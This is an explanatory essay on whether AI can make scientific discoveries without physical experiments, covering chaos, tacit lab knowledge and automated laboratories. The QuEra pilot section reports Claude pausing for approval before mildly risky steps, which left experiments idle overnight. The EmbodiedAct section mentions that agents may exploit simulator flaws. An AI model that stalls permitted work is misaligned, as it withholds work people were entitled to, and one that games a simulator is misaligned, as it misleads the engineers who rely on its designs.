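The limit is probably a little less strict than the blog post suggests. Chaotropy assumes that the tracking error is random from frame to frame. If so, a forecaster could combine many frames from just before the start to estimate the starting state better than one frame allows. Averaging a hundred independent readings reduces random error about tenfold, which on the blog's figures would add another second to the forecast. The real gain would be smaller, because the pendulum moves between frames and the equations that connect the frames are imperfect. Reasoning can therefore get more precision out of existing measurements, but the gain grows only logarithmically with the number of frames. Adding one more second would take a hundred times as many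 frames again, and older frames help less and less because errors grow as the forecaster carries them forward.

One pendulum, one camera and one small network can't show how far ahead AI could predict other systems. The formula is general, but *λ* has to be measured for each system. For many systems, such as an ordinary single pendulum, it is zero or negative, so errors do not grow exponentially. Where *λ* is positive, it can still be tiny. The planets' orbits are chaotic, but errors grow so slowly that astronomers can predict the planets' positions for millions of years. The atmosphere is also chaotic, but forecasters have added about a day of useful prediction per decade. Chaotropy points out that the European weather centre uses about 60 million quality-checked observations a day, and that the machine-learning models that now match or beat its equation-based forecasts start from the same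 fresh data. These models have no sensors of their own but depend on a worldwide network of them.

### Averages, control and unused data

Most scientific questions do not require predicting where a particular object will be at a particular moment. The molecules in a gas collide chaotically, so nobody can follow one for long, but physicists can calculate the pressure of the gas very accurately because it is an average over all of them. Similarly, a climate model cannot predict whether it will rain in Oslo on a given day in three years, but it can predict that July will be warmer than January. *T* limits forecasts of a chaotic system's exact state, but the system's statistics can remain predictable for much longer.

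This weakens the blog post's conclusion, which extends the argument from pendulums to rocket engines and room-temperature superconductors. Burning fuel is turbulent, so chaos does matter in a rocket engine. But a given superconductor sample has the same critical temperature each time somebody cools it, so chaos doesn't stop anyone from calculating that temperature. The calculation is difficult because the quantum equations for many electrons are too hard to solve exactly, and the usual approximations leave things out, as the vanadium compound suggests. Better approximations may reduce the need to measure, but the formula for *T* can't be used to work out by how much.

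People also avoid chaos or suppress it. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up ramps that return it, which keeps it away from the disks. Engineers can hold a double pendulum upright by shaking its pivot up and down very fast, without predicting its free motion. Other kinds of control use constant feedback, so the forecast has to last only until the next measurement. A dragonfly hunts this way. It takes 200 to 500 milliseconds to intercept its prey and corrects its course within 30 to 70 milliseconds when the prey turns, and chaotropy reports that it succeeds about 95% of the time.

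The ability to control chaotic systems is a good reply to the claim that chaos makes superhuman planning impossible. It is a weaker reply to the argument that science needs physical measurement, because control requires a device that acts on the system and usually one that senses it. For example, a disembodied AI could design the shaking pivot, but it would need a motor to shake it.

Another reply is that humans face the same limits and still discover a great deal, so anyone who argues that chaos puts a low ceiling on AI must also explain how science has got this far. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on what might follow human-level AI, adds that theoretical limits often matter little in practice, because approximate solutions can perform very well with much less computation. Computing perfect play in chess would take far too long, but programs that approximate it have beaten the best human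 players for decades. The paper also concedes that, for many problems, we may be able to learn how good an approximation is only by finding it and running it.

*Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (2025) makes the opposing case from the same kind of theory. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argues that many natural processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict their outcome faster than by letting them run, but that there must always be pockets of regularity where shortcuts exist. According to the paper, researchers usually cannot deduce where these pockets are and have to find them by experiment or simulation. That seems right for unexplored areas. But the literature already records many regularities that nobody has noticed, as the enzyme system in the DNA databases suggests, and nobody knows how many are left to find there.

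### Predicting bacterial colonies that the model had not seen

If an AI could predict the results of experiments well enough, scientists could stop doing them. Google has tested a modest version of this. Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, gave the Co-Scientist system photographs of engineered *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Its colonies spread in patterns that depend on the dose of IPTG, a chemical that switches on the engineered genes. Mapping how the patterns change with dose normally means mixing each dose, growing the bacteria and scanning every plate.

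The researchers supplied images of colonies at some doses and asked Co-Scientist to predict the colonies at doses in between. The comparison data were unpublished, so the system could not have memorised them. According to 机器之心's *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (2026), a Chinese technology report on the paper, the predicted colonies did not differ significantly from the laboratory's on three of four measures of shape. They did differ on the fourth, roundness, because they were too neat. The system also predicted correctly that a control strain would not respond to the dose.

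"Not significantly different" is weaker than "the same", because a test on a few plates can miss a real difference. Each prediction was also an interpolation between measured doses, which works when the response changes smoothly. If the bacteria switched abruptly to a new pattern between two measured doses and then switched back, the images would not show it. Schmidgall and colleagues did not test whether the system could predict the behaviour of a genetic circuit that was new to it.

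The test is useful within those limits. A laboratory could grow a few plates, use the model to predict the rest of the curve, and focus its remaining effort where the prediction is least certain or most surprising. It would still need experiments, but fewer of them.

Other researchers use synthetic images as training data instead of as predictions. *Genome-to-Image Translation* (2026) describes a model that generates images of *E. coli* colonies from the bacteria's genetic data. Its developers used the images to improve a second model that classifies bacteria by antibiotic resistance. Synthetic images can help a classifier make better use of laboratory measurements, but they are not evidence of what real colonies look like.

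### Watching a simulation as it runs

A simulation can also test a design that hasn't been built. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions*, built EmbodiedAct, a system in which a language model works inside MATLAB, an engineering modelling program. Most agents write a simulation, wait for it to finish and read the output. EmbodiedAct receives the values as the simulation produces them, and it can stop the run if, say, an oscillation starts to grow. It then repairs the code, adjusts the design or makes a new plan.

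The researchers tested it on 45 engineering design tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the language model.

| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in text only | 48.0 |
| Writing and running code, then reading the result | 55.4 |
| EmbodiedAct without the ability to watch the run | 56.5 |
| EmbodiedAct without the ability to make a new plan | 65.0 |
| Full EmbodiedAct | 70.6 |

Most of the gain came from watching the run. One task was to design a controller that keeps an object floating on a magnetic field. A textbook method, which replaces the system with a simpler one, overshot the target position by 35%, above the 20% limit. EmbodiedAct split the model of the system into three parts so that it could monitor what happened inside, and it met all five requirements after two rounds of adjustment.

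Zhang and colleagues call this embodiment, but a program that perceives and acts on a simulator still has no contact with the physical world. The result is evidence that frequent feedback helps an AI design things, even when the feedback isn't physical. It provides little evidence about whether the designs would work. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent may exploit flaws in a simulator and produce a design that fails in reality.

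A simulation works out the consequences of the rules its programmers gave it. The results can surprise them, because the consequences may be hard to foresee, but finding out that a rule is missing requires comparing the simulation with the world. Developing the Saturn V rocket's main engine took about 3,200 full-scale tests, according to chaotropy, and about 2,000 of them went into fixing a destructive interaction between the flame and the sound waves in the chamber. Engineers with modern simulations would probably need far fewer tests, but they would still fire the engine before a crewed flight.

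Nuclear weapons are perhaps the clearest case of simulation replacing a physical test. The United States has not exploded one since 1992 and relies on supercomputer simulations to judge whether its ageing weapons still work. But physicists built and checked those simulations with data from more than a thousand earlier explosions, and they still run laboratory experiments on the materials. Simulation is a much better substitute for further tests of something well measured than for the first test of something new.

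### Access to instruments

These limits do not depend on whether the researcher has a body. A human geneticist who had only the table of 100 cells could not tell which gene was in control, and the most experienced physicist could not forecast the pendulum beyond what the camera's precision allows. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that superintelligent systems need experiments just as much. Such a system would hardly need its intelligence if tests were cheap and fast, because it could try everything, but it has to wait for slow and expensive tests as humans do.

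The dilemma leaves out the middle ground, in which a better reasoner needs fewer tests. The same work estimates that there are around 10³³ possible drug-like molecules, which is far too many to test one by one. In the ideal case, each yes-or-no test would rule out half of the remaining candidates, and about 110 tests would identify a particular molecule, because 2¹¹⁰ is roughly 10³³. Real tests are much less efficient. Zitnik's *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. A test of one molecule also gives information about others only if a theory connects them. Intelligence could therefore save an enormous number of experiments, but a reasoner that doesn't already know the answer would still need some.

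To answer questions that reasoning and simulation can't, an AI needs a way to take measurements and make interventions, which need not resemble a body. Weather models get their measurements through a data feed. *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (Poltorak, 2026) describes a software agent, built by Arun Bansil's team at Northeastern University, that sets up X-ray experiments, runs them and changes course as results arrive. Even a dexterous robot could not have found that Zr3ScRe8 loses its resistance at 6 kelvin without cooling equipment, whereas a program with no hands could have read the temperature from the instrument once a technician had loaded the sample.

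## Can AI acquire the hands-on knowledge of a laboratory?

Technicians usually learn from a colleague, rather than a manual, how firmly to press down a sample when mounting it in a cooling apparatus. The skill argument holds that AI cannot get this sort of knowledge by reading. Whether this obstacle lasts depends on why nobody has written the knowledge down. People could easily record some of it but haven't, and some of it might be useless on paper.

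### Polanyi's bicycle and Collins's laser

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s and 1960s, summarising it as "we can know more than we can tell". Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, retell his example of recognising a face. Most people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but can't say how they do it. Police used to give witnesses a kit of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines to assemble into a likeness. The kit worked only because witnesses could already tell which drawn features matched the face they remembered.

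Putting a skill into words doesn't always help anyone to acquire it. Polanyi worked out the rule by which cyclists stay upright. They steer into the fall, and for a bicycle leaning at an angle *θ* and moving at speed *v*, the curve they have to follow is

*1/r = g tan θ / v²*

where *r* is the radius of the curve and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A cyclist who slows to half the speed must therefore turn four times as sharply for the same lean. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride.

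In the early 1970s Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, studied groups that were trying to build a TEA laser, a type of carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the design in 1970, and journal articles described it. Collins reported in 1974 that no group had built a working laser from written sources alone. Every successful group had been in personal contact with people who already had one. Talking to a go-between who had not built one was not enough, and some groups failed even after long contact with a successful group.

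Whether the laser worked depended partly on the length of a wire. The electrical pulse through the gas has to be very fast, or it collapses into a spark, and a long wire between the capacitor and the electrode slows it down. Some early builders kept the wire short because they had copied the layout of a working laser. They didn't know the length mattered, so they could not have told a reader to keep it short. Once physicists understood the effect, they could explain it in one sentence.

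Collins observed a small number of groups and did not assign which ones had contact with other builders, so the groups that sought contact may also have been more determined. They could presumably have learned some of what they picked up on visits from a better article. His study is good evidence that the published articles left out something essential, but weaker evidence that no text could have supplied it.

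### Why knowledge goes unwritten

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. According to Chuma and colleagues, he thought that people could make relational knowledge explicit and that machines could reproduce somatic knowledge, but that neither would happen with collective knowledge in the foreseeable future.

| Kind | Why it is not written down | Example in a laboratory | How a machine might get it |
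|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | People hide it, don't notice it, or don't realise that others need it | How hard to shake a mixture | Fuller records |
| Somatic | It is a trained ability of the body | Feeling a thick liquid drag in the pipette | Sensors and practice |
| Collective | It belongs to a community and changes with it | How many failures to expect before doubting a result | Taking part in the community, or perhaps reading what its members write to one another |

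Relational knowledge goes unrecorded for social reasons, so better records would supply it. Stanford University (2026) describes a case in which research groups at four US institutions could not get their results to agree. Testing revealed several causes, and one of the biggest was how hard each group shook or stirred the mixture. The results became more consistent once the groups had standardised their methods further. Following an instruction about stirring takes no special manual skill, but the groups first had to discover that the instruction was needed.

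AI developers are now trying to collect knowledge of this kind. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) concedes that its underlying models lack the craft scientists use to coax a cell line into growing. As a partial remedy it offers "skills", which are instructions, often simple text files, that a scientist writes to tell an AI agent how to do a task. Laboratories can also give agents access to their old notebooks. This works only for knowledge that the scientist has noticed, so a builder who had copied the short wire would not have thought to put it in a skill file.

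Riding a bicycle is an example of somatic knowledge. Collins argued in *Bicycling on the Moon* that the only reason people cannot ride by following Polanyi's rule is that they fall over faster than they can calculate. In weak enough gravity, they might have time. A machine that calculates fast enough can use such a rule on Earth, and engineers have built robots that ride bicycles. On this view, people's inability to put a skill into words reflects the limits of human brains and muscles and is no reason to think that a machine cannot have the skill.

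A machine may not need the rule. Chuma and colleagues mention a commercial face-recognition system that turns each face into a list of numbers that no one can interpret, then looks for a match. Polanyi's witness can recognize a face without being able to explain how, and the system's developers could not write down how it does so either. A neural network can learn from examples that nobody has explained, if somebody can supply them.

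For hands-on work, the examples have to come from sensors. Some liquid-handling robots detect drag by measuring the pressure in the pipette, and they draw up thick liquids more slowly. *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes a Google system that continuously updates a model of the workbench, including the position of the robot arm, the volume in each well and the number of pipette tips left. Before sending a command, the system checks that the tip won't crash into anything or draw up air. It also keeps video and a log of every movement so that people can review what went wrong.

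Robots can already do some delicate manual work. Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and many physicists still make it by peeling graphite with adhesive tape and searching for good flakes under a microscope, a skill students learn by practice. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Run Robot Lab Creates Graphene and Builds Quantum Devices* (2026) reports that Qumus, a Princeton University system that combines language models with cameras and robotic equipment, made graphene and built transistors from atomically thin materials without human intervention.

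Collective knowledge is harder to pin down. Collins's example is riding a bicycle in traffic, which takes balance but also an understanding of what other road users expect, which differs from city to city. A later study of his suggests what the equivalent in science might be. For about twenty years, Western physicists could not reproduce Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set ringing. A group in Glasgow succeeded after working alongside the Russians. The Glasgow physicists learned tricks, such as how to grease the thread that held the crystal, but also how patient they would have to be and whether to trust the original result.

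Collins's forecast about collective knowledge looks less likely to hold than it did in 2010. The clearest example of such knowledge is ordinary language, with its shifting conventions about what is appropriate to say, and language models have learned much of this from text. They could probably learn many of the conventions of a scientific field the same way. They would find less text about the sort of thing the Glasgow group learned, because scientists rarely publish how often they failed before an experiment worked.

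### Twelve scientists on AI at the bench

Hardly anyone had asked scientists who work with their hands what AI does for them. For *Beyond the Desk* (2026), Hou, Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 such scientists with 2 to 28 years of experience, at their workplaces where possible. They included neuroscientists who operate on rodents, researchers who make fuel capsules for nuclear fusion, a biochemist, and a cognitive scientist who studies primates in the field. Each showed how they worked, explained what part AI played, and sketched an ideal assistant.

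The interviews pointed to three barriers. The consequences of a mistake were often too serious to risk, as when a neuroscientist implants sensors in a rodent's brain. Some settings, such as a clean room full of delicate equipment, could make AI difficult to use at all. And participants did not think AI could match the judgement and physical skill of an expert, such as a roboticist who had to improvise materials to get an experiment running at a remote volcano.

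Only the last of these is the skill argument. A more reliable model would reduce the first, and a hands-free device might deal with much of the second, even if the AI knew no more about laboratory technique.

Hou and colleagues explain the third barrier by arguing that unwritten knowledge is, by definition, absent from the text that language models learn from, and that video would not capture how a fuel capsule feels when it is wrong. The point about touch is good, though a force sensor could record part of that feel. The point about text is too hasty, because a fact that appears in no document may still follow from several documents together, and a good reader can work it out.

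The participants mostly sketched assistants that monitor and record. They wanted AI to track the state of a task, organise the whole laboratory's knowledge, look after the scientists' own health, scout field sites and do physical chores. But they did not want to lose the chance to, as one of them put it, "do the actual work". An assistant that organised a laboratory's knowledge would also collect relational knowledge, so scientists who want AI only in the background might end up recording much of the knowledge it lacks.

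A study like this can show what some scientists think and why, but not whether they are right about what AI can do. Hou and colleagues recruited a small, mostly American sample through emails, word of mouth and introductions from earlier participants. Most participants understood "AI" to mean chatbots such as ChatGPT, and about half used it sporadically or rarely. Scientists who have seldom asked a model for help at the bench have little evidence about how good that help would be.

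### A recipe for a home-built furnace

Google tested this directly with a model, in the same project that predicted the shapes of bacterial colonies. The task was to grow semiconductor crystals a single layer thick by chemical vapour deposition. In this method, a furnace heats powders (the precursors) until they turn to vapour, a gas carries the vapour along a quartz tube, and crystals form on a flat surface inside.

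Published recipes for such crystals are hard to repeat. Small differences in the tube, gas flow or powder position can change what grows, and according to 机器之心, researchers often spend weeks or months adjusting the settings for their own furnace. The systematic review *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis?* (2026) uses the growth of molybdenum disulfide, one of these semiconductors, as one of its two cases and cites Collins's work on sapphire.

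Researchers told Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model that reasons at length before it answers, how they had built their furnace and which chemicals they had. Within minutes it chose the gas flows, the heating schedule, and the amounts and placement of the powder, and wrote the code that ran the furnace. According to *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, all three semiconductors grew as single layers at the first attempt: molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide. 机器之心 adds that the team had never grown the last two in that furnace, that a run took about an hour, and that at least five repeats confirmed the results.

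Knowing how one's own furnace behaves looks like a standard example of laboratory craft. Here a model that had never heated anything worked out a usable part of that knowledge from a description and from what it had read. This is the best evidence so far against a strong version of the skill argument, according to which text conveys no such knowledge.

A defender of the argument could reply that gas flows and temperatures are numbers anyone can write down, so they may never have been tacit in Polanyi's sense. The defender could also point out that people still loaded the samples by hand. The Japanese news site TechFeed reports that the crystals from the quick recipes were smaller and less even than those from optimised ones. Schmidgall, the lead author, said it was unknown whether the recipes would work in other laboratories. The test was also small, with three materials in one furnace, and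 had no comparison group of experienced people working from the same description.

The first reply narrows the argument, because if settings that take skilled people weeks to find do not count as tacit knowledge, then less of laboratory skill is tacit than the argument assumed. The tacit part that remains is the physical handling, such as loading, cleaning and sealing the tube.

The people who described the furnace also decided which of its features to mention. A description of an early TEA laser would probably have left out the length of the wire, and no reader could have been sure that the wire was short. The model did well partly because researchers already knew which facts about a furnace matter to growing these crystals.

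### The oxygen leak

In a harder project, the same team asked Co-Scientist for a safer way to make an MXene, a layered material of titanium and carbon. The usual route involves dangerous etching chemicals, and a known furnace method needs titanium tetrachloride, which is toxic and reacts with air. Co-Scientist produced 272 candidate plans. The researchers chose from the highest-ranked plans and refined them over 25 rounds of experiments with human feedback. The final recipe used a different chlorine compound, hexachloroethane, and produced a layered crystal that resembled the target in X-ray pattern, composition and appearance under an electron microscope. Further experiments are needed to confirm where its atoms are. The yield was low, and much of the material had oxidised.

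When the team first tried to repeat the result, only 11.5% of attempts worked. 机器之心 reports that the main problem was oxygen leaking into a poorly sealed furnace, not the chemistry the AI had proposed. After the researchers cleaned the quartz tube, replaced the sealing rings and improved their maintenance, the success rate rose to 68%.

A fault like this can mislead any researcher who judges a recipe by its results. Suppose a laboratory drops a recipe if its first three attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, a recipe that works 11.5% of the time fails all three with probability 0.885³, or about 69%. At a success rate of 68%, the probability is 0.32³, or about 3%. With the leak, the laboratory would probably have abandoned a good recipe, and an AI that learned from the outcome would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the chemistry.

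Reading could not have revealed the leak, because it was a fact about one furnace at one time. Finding it was therefore a problem of measurement as much as of skill. An oxygen sensor in the tube could have detected it, and so could a pressure gauge, since the pressure in a leaking tube rises after the tube is pumped out and closed. A model that received those readings could have prompted the researchers to check the seals. The oxidised crystals were another clue, but an ambiguous one, because MXenes also oxidise when they are taken out into the air.

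The AI lacked a record that nobody had thought to make. People at the machine have an advantage because they can notice things they had not planned to check, such as a worn ring they see while changing the tube. A robot with a fixed set of sensors may miss what its designers did not expect, although automated laboratories are getting better at recovering from faults. Replacing the ring still requires hands or a machine that can do the same job.

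### Can AI advice make up for inexperience?

If language models have substantial laboratory skill, people who have none should be able to learn it from them. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work through a series of tasks in a biology laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The investigators assessing the work did not know who had used AI.

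Few people in either group completed the whole series, and those with AI were no more likely to do so. They succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They also tended to get further through the steps of a task. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models gave a modest benefit at most.

The result fits Collins's finding, since both groups had plenty of written instructions and most novices still failed. But it doesn't separate several possible causes. A novice may not know what to ask, may not notice a detail the model needs, or may understand the advice and be unable to carry it out. Only the last is a lack of manual skill. The furnace recipes avoided all these difficulties because experienced researchers described the equipment and loaded the samples. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker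 than current ones, so it gives little evidence of how much help a novice could get now. A trial of an assistant that watches the novice's hands through a camera would separate the causes better, because the novice would not have to know what to report.

AI advice might also affect how people acquire skills. Chuma and colleagues cite a study in which software developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood it less well than those who learned without it. They also cite a study in which experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel, found fewer growths without AI after they had got used to working with it. Neither study took place in a research laboratory. But people learn to suspect a leaking seal by working on experiments that fail, and a laboratory that leaves troubleshooting to AI may train fewer people who would think to check for one.

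## How does an automated laboratory choose and run its own experiments?

In an automated laboratory, also called a self-driving laboratory, machines carry out the experiments. Many of these laboratories work in a closed loop, where software, rather than a person, uses the result of one experiment to choose the next. This gives an AI measurements it would otherwise lack, but the software can respond only to what the instruments record.

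### One turn of the cycle

In 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had an AI agent measure a dose-response curve, which shows how strongly a substance acts at different concentrations. They used a dye in place of a drug. The agent controlled a liquid-handling machine, a robot arm, cameras, and a plate reader, which takes optical readings from a plastic plate of small wells. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, which summarizes several such pilots, the experiment went roughly as follows.

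1. **Propose:** the agent planned a series of dilutions, starting from 200 micrograms per millilitre.
2. **Translate:** software turned the plan into commands for each machine.
3. **Check:** the system looked for problems such as a missing plate or a busy reader.
4. **Execute:** the machines mixed the dilutions and moved the plate to the reader.
5. **Measure:** the reader recorded the signal from each well.
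6. **Update:** the agent fitted a curve and found the fit too poor, because the strongest concentrations had saturated the reading.
7. **Repeat:** the agent discarded the plate, started again from 100 micrograms per millilitre and accepted the second curve.

Most automated laboratories follow some version of these steps, but many leave the first and sixth to people. Zhuang and colleagues describe platforms that carry out long chemical procedures without analysing the results along the way. More advanced platforms measure each product and use a statistical method, often Bayesian optimisation, to choose what to make next.

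### Scoring the options

Suppose a laboratory wants the material that scores highest on some test, and the best result so far is *f* = 5. A statistical model uses the earlier results to predict a mean score *μ* for each untested material, with an uncertainty *σ*. If the laboratory always tested the material with the highest mean, it would stay close to what it has already tried, but if it always tested the most uncertain one, it would waste experiments on materials that are probably bad.

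A common compromise is to calculate the expected improvement, the average amount by which an option would beat *f* if every result below *f* counts as zero. If the model's prediction follows a bell curve, this is

*EI = (μ − f)Φ(z) + σφ(z)*, with *z = (μ − f)/σ*

Φ(*z*) is the probability that the option beats *f*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. The first term grows with the predicted score and the second with the uncertainty.

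Option A has a mean of 5.2 and an uncertainty of 0.1, so *z* is 2 and the expected improvement is 0.2 × 0.977 + 0.1 × 0.054, or about 0.20. Option B has a mean of 4.8 and an uncertainty of 1.0, so *z* is −0.2 and the expected improvement is −0.2 × 0.421 + 1.0 × 0.391, or about 0.31. A would almost certainly beat the record, but only slightly. B has a 42% chance of beating it, possibly by a lot, so the laboratory tests B.

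The result also changes the model's predictions for similar materials. Suppose option C starts with the same mean and uncertainty as B, and the model assumes their scores have a correlation of 0.8. After the laboratory measures B, C's mean moves by 0.8 times the difference between B's measured and predicted scores, and C's uncertainty falls to √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6. The table assumes that A is unrelated to the other two and that the measurement has no error.

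| Option | Expected improvement before the test | If B scores 4.3 | If B scores 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | about 0 |
| B | 0.31 | already tested | already tested |
| C | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

If B gives a poor result, the laboratory goes back to A. If B gives a good one, the record rises to 5.8, which A has almost no chance of beating, so the laboratory tries C.

The method needs no theory of why B did well, but people have to choose the score, the list of options and the measure of similarity. If the best recipe contains an ingredient that nobody listed, the laboratory will never try it. Expected improvement also counts only the gain from the next experiment. A control is a comparison test that shows whether a result means what it seems to mean. It can't set a new record, so its expected improvement is zero, and the laboratory will run controls only if somebody builds them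 into the procedure.

Zhuang and colleagues make the related criticism that when an experiment fails, these systems adjust their settings rather than revise a hypothesis. Adjusting settings is good enough for many industrial problems.

### What a language model adds

A language model can change the list of experimental options. In a test by OpenAI, GPT-5 tried to improve a standard method for inserting a gene into a plasmid, a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria. The researchers dropped the usual requirements that the reaction take place in one step and at a constant temperature. In each round GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 different reactions, using the results of earlier rounds. A statistical optimiser could have tuned the temperature only if someone had first included it as a variable. A language model can also write the code that runs the machines, search the literature for an explanation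 of an odd result, or suggest a control.

A language model's confidence may not mean anything. The uncertainty estimate *σ* in Bayesian optimisation can be wrong too, but it comes from a stated rule, and anyone can compare it with the results. A language model also can't guarantee that a procedure will work on real equipment, so laboratories put checks between the program and the machine. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents that act on physical systems, describes an early set-up in which GPT-4 wrote programs for a liquid-handling robot. The manufacturer's simulator returned any errors to GPT-4, which had up to five rounds to correct them. Another system, AEGIS, compares each procedure with a database of rules before the run and monitors the pipette's path during it.

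### How an agent reaches the instruments

Most laboratory instruments come with their own software, and specialists can take weeks or months to connect several of them. In August 2026 Anthropic gave a first group of laboratories and manufacturers access to the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which it began developing with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical institute in Virginia. Each device gets a driver, a program that accepts simple commands such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature). Users add notes in ordinary language about things the code does not reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm, or an agent interviews them to collect this information. Like Google's skill files, the notes can include only what somebody has noticed. The driver uses the notes to produce a file for the agent that lists what the device measures, what it can adjust and which safety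 limits apply.

Agents can send commands one at a time or combine them in a program. A program helps when a device has to react faster than a language model can reason. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, reports that MHS works with any company's models, but that some equipment has no programming interface and cannot connect without changes. Carnegie Mellon's plate reader had no such interface, so the team's driver operated the reader's on-screen controls. Laboratories already had open standards for connecting instruments, including SiLA 2, which noze dates to 2018. According to noze, MHS is new in that it describes each device in a form meant for a language model.

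### Relocking a laser

QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers out of individual atoms, ran the best-documented pilot. Its lasers have to hold their frequency to about one part in a trillion. Vibration or a change in temperature can shift a laser's frequency, and the laser may then settle at a neighbouring frequency, where it looks stable even though the frequency is wrong. An expert has to move a coarse control far enough to return the laser to the correct frequency, readjust the fine controls, and compare the result with an independent measurement of the wavelength. That takes 5 to 10 minutes, sometimes after a drive to the laboratory at night.

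QuEra gave Claude control of a laser on a test bench, within limits that people had set. According to noze, four fresh copies of Claude divided the work. One proposed a way to make recovery from faults faster or more reliable, the second wrote it into a program, the third ran the program on the laser and logged what happened, and the fourth read the log and decided what to change. They repeated this loop hundreds of times overnight. The old program, written by people, followed a fixed sequence of steps. Claude's version reads the instruments first and uses only the controls needed for the particular fault.

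QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports that the new program recovered the right frequency in 695 of 700 trials, or 99.3%, and Anthropic gives the same percentage. The trials covered seven kinds of disturbance, 100 times each, and recovery took between 0.9 and 14 seconds. In the five failures, the program correctly reported that it had not succeeded. The old program had worked 58% of the time and taken about 150 seconds per attempt, according to noze. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a blog essay on the pilots, points out that the work on the new program took several months in Anthropic's account and two to three weeks in QuEra's.

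The team chose the seven disturbances, so the test doesn't show how the program would handle others. During the pilot, the laser lost its frequency 43 times on its own, and the program recovered it every time. That is encouraging, but 43 successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. The finished program runs without any AI, so the 99.3% measures a tool that Claude developed, not how well Claude would handle a fault as it happened.

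The pilot is relevant to the skill argument because QuEra describes laser expertise as know-how that passes from student to student. Claude gained a usable version of it by trying things on the laser and watching the instruments. It therefore met the skill argument's condition of learning by practice, but without hands. Claude also tuned the twelve settings that determine how steadily the laser holds its frequency. Measured with an independent instrument, the laser was as quiet with Claude's settings as with a specialist's across most of the range. It was much quieter near 220 kilohertz, where the specialist's settings had left a resonance that the usual instruments don't show.

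### Pauses, bubbles and induced faults

Claude was less useful for hardware problems. QuEra found that it could not diagnose physical faults, and the company's laser expert had to steer it away from plausible but wrong ideas more than once. Claude also often stopped to ask for approval before actions it judged even slightly risky. Nobody was there at night to answer, so some experiments waited until morning. QuEra preferred these delays to an agent that was not cautious enough.

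At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude was adjusting how fast a machine pipetted a protein solution when bubbles formed and caused an error. Claude tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. The researchers had to explain that the problem was physical and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude did so for the rest of the run, and the team saved the advice as an instruction for later runs. Anyone who has poured a soapy liquid would probably have guessed the remedy, so this is a small piece of evidence for the skill argument, although one sentence was enough to supply the missing knowledge.

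The Carnegie Mellon team tested safety by creating six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, a device that did not respond, and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any machine moved. The test was small and covered only faults the team had thought of.

The blog essay argues that limits like these protect the equipment but not the experiment. When the Carnegie Mellon agent threw away its first plate, it judged a measurement to be bad, used up new material and changed the range of concentrations. A laboratory might want to allow one of these without the others. The agent's choice was sensible and cheap with a dye, but the same choice could be a disaster with the last of a patient's tissue, even if every machine stayed within its limits. A system at the University of Washington instead watches a reaction that copies DNA and asks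 the researcher whether to stop.

### Google's digital twin

VERID, the Google system described earlier, keeps a running model of a workbench. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) call the model a digital twin because it stays linked to the real bench and carries over from one run to the next. Before sending each block of commands to the robot, the software runs it on a copy of the twin, skipping the waiting times. If that works, the software checks the commands again against the current state of the bench, then sends them.

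In one test, an agent running on a preview version of Google's Gemini 4 planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. Eight tips need at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulation rejected the move. The agent mixed the liquid with seven tips instead, which caused readings from the eighth channel to come out 28% to 47% too low, as if that channel were delivering too little dye.

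As a control, the agent then repeated the mixing with the first tip left out instead of the eighth, and the low reading moved to the first channel. So the eighth channel had been working properly. Mixing had coated the insides of the other seven tips with concentrated dye, which added about 40% to what they delivered. The simulation could not predict this because the twin tracked volumes and positions but not the film of liquid inside a tip. A check before the run can catch a mistake only if the mistake breaks a rule in the model.

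Such an error can grow large over repeated steps. In a second test, the robot was supposed to halve the concentration of four dyes at each of eleven steps, but it diluted three of them only 1.4 to 1.5 times per step. At 1.45 times per step, eleven steps dilute a liquid about 60-fold instead of 2,048-fold. The agent suspected poor mixing. A person watching the side-view video saw dye collecting at the bottom of the wells and some tips pressed against the well floor, which partly blocked them. The agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixed from bottom to top, and each step then diluted the dye 1.92 to 1.99 times.

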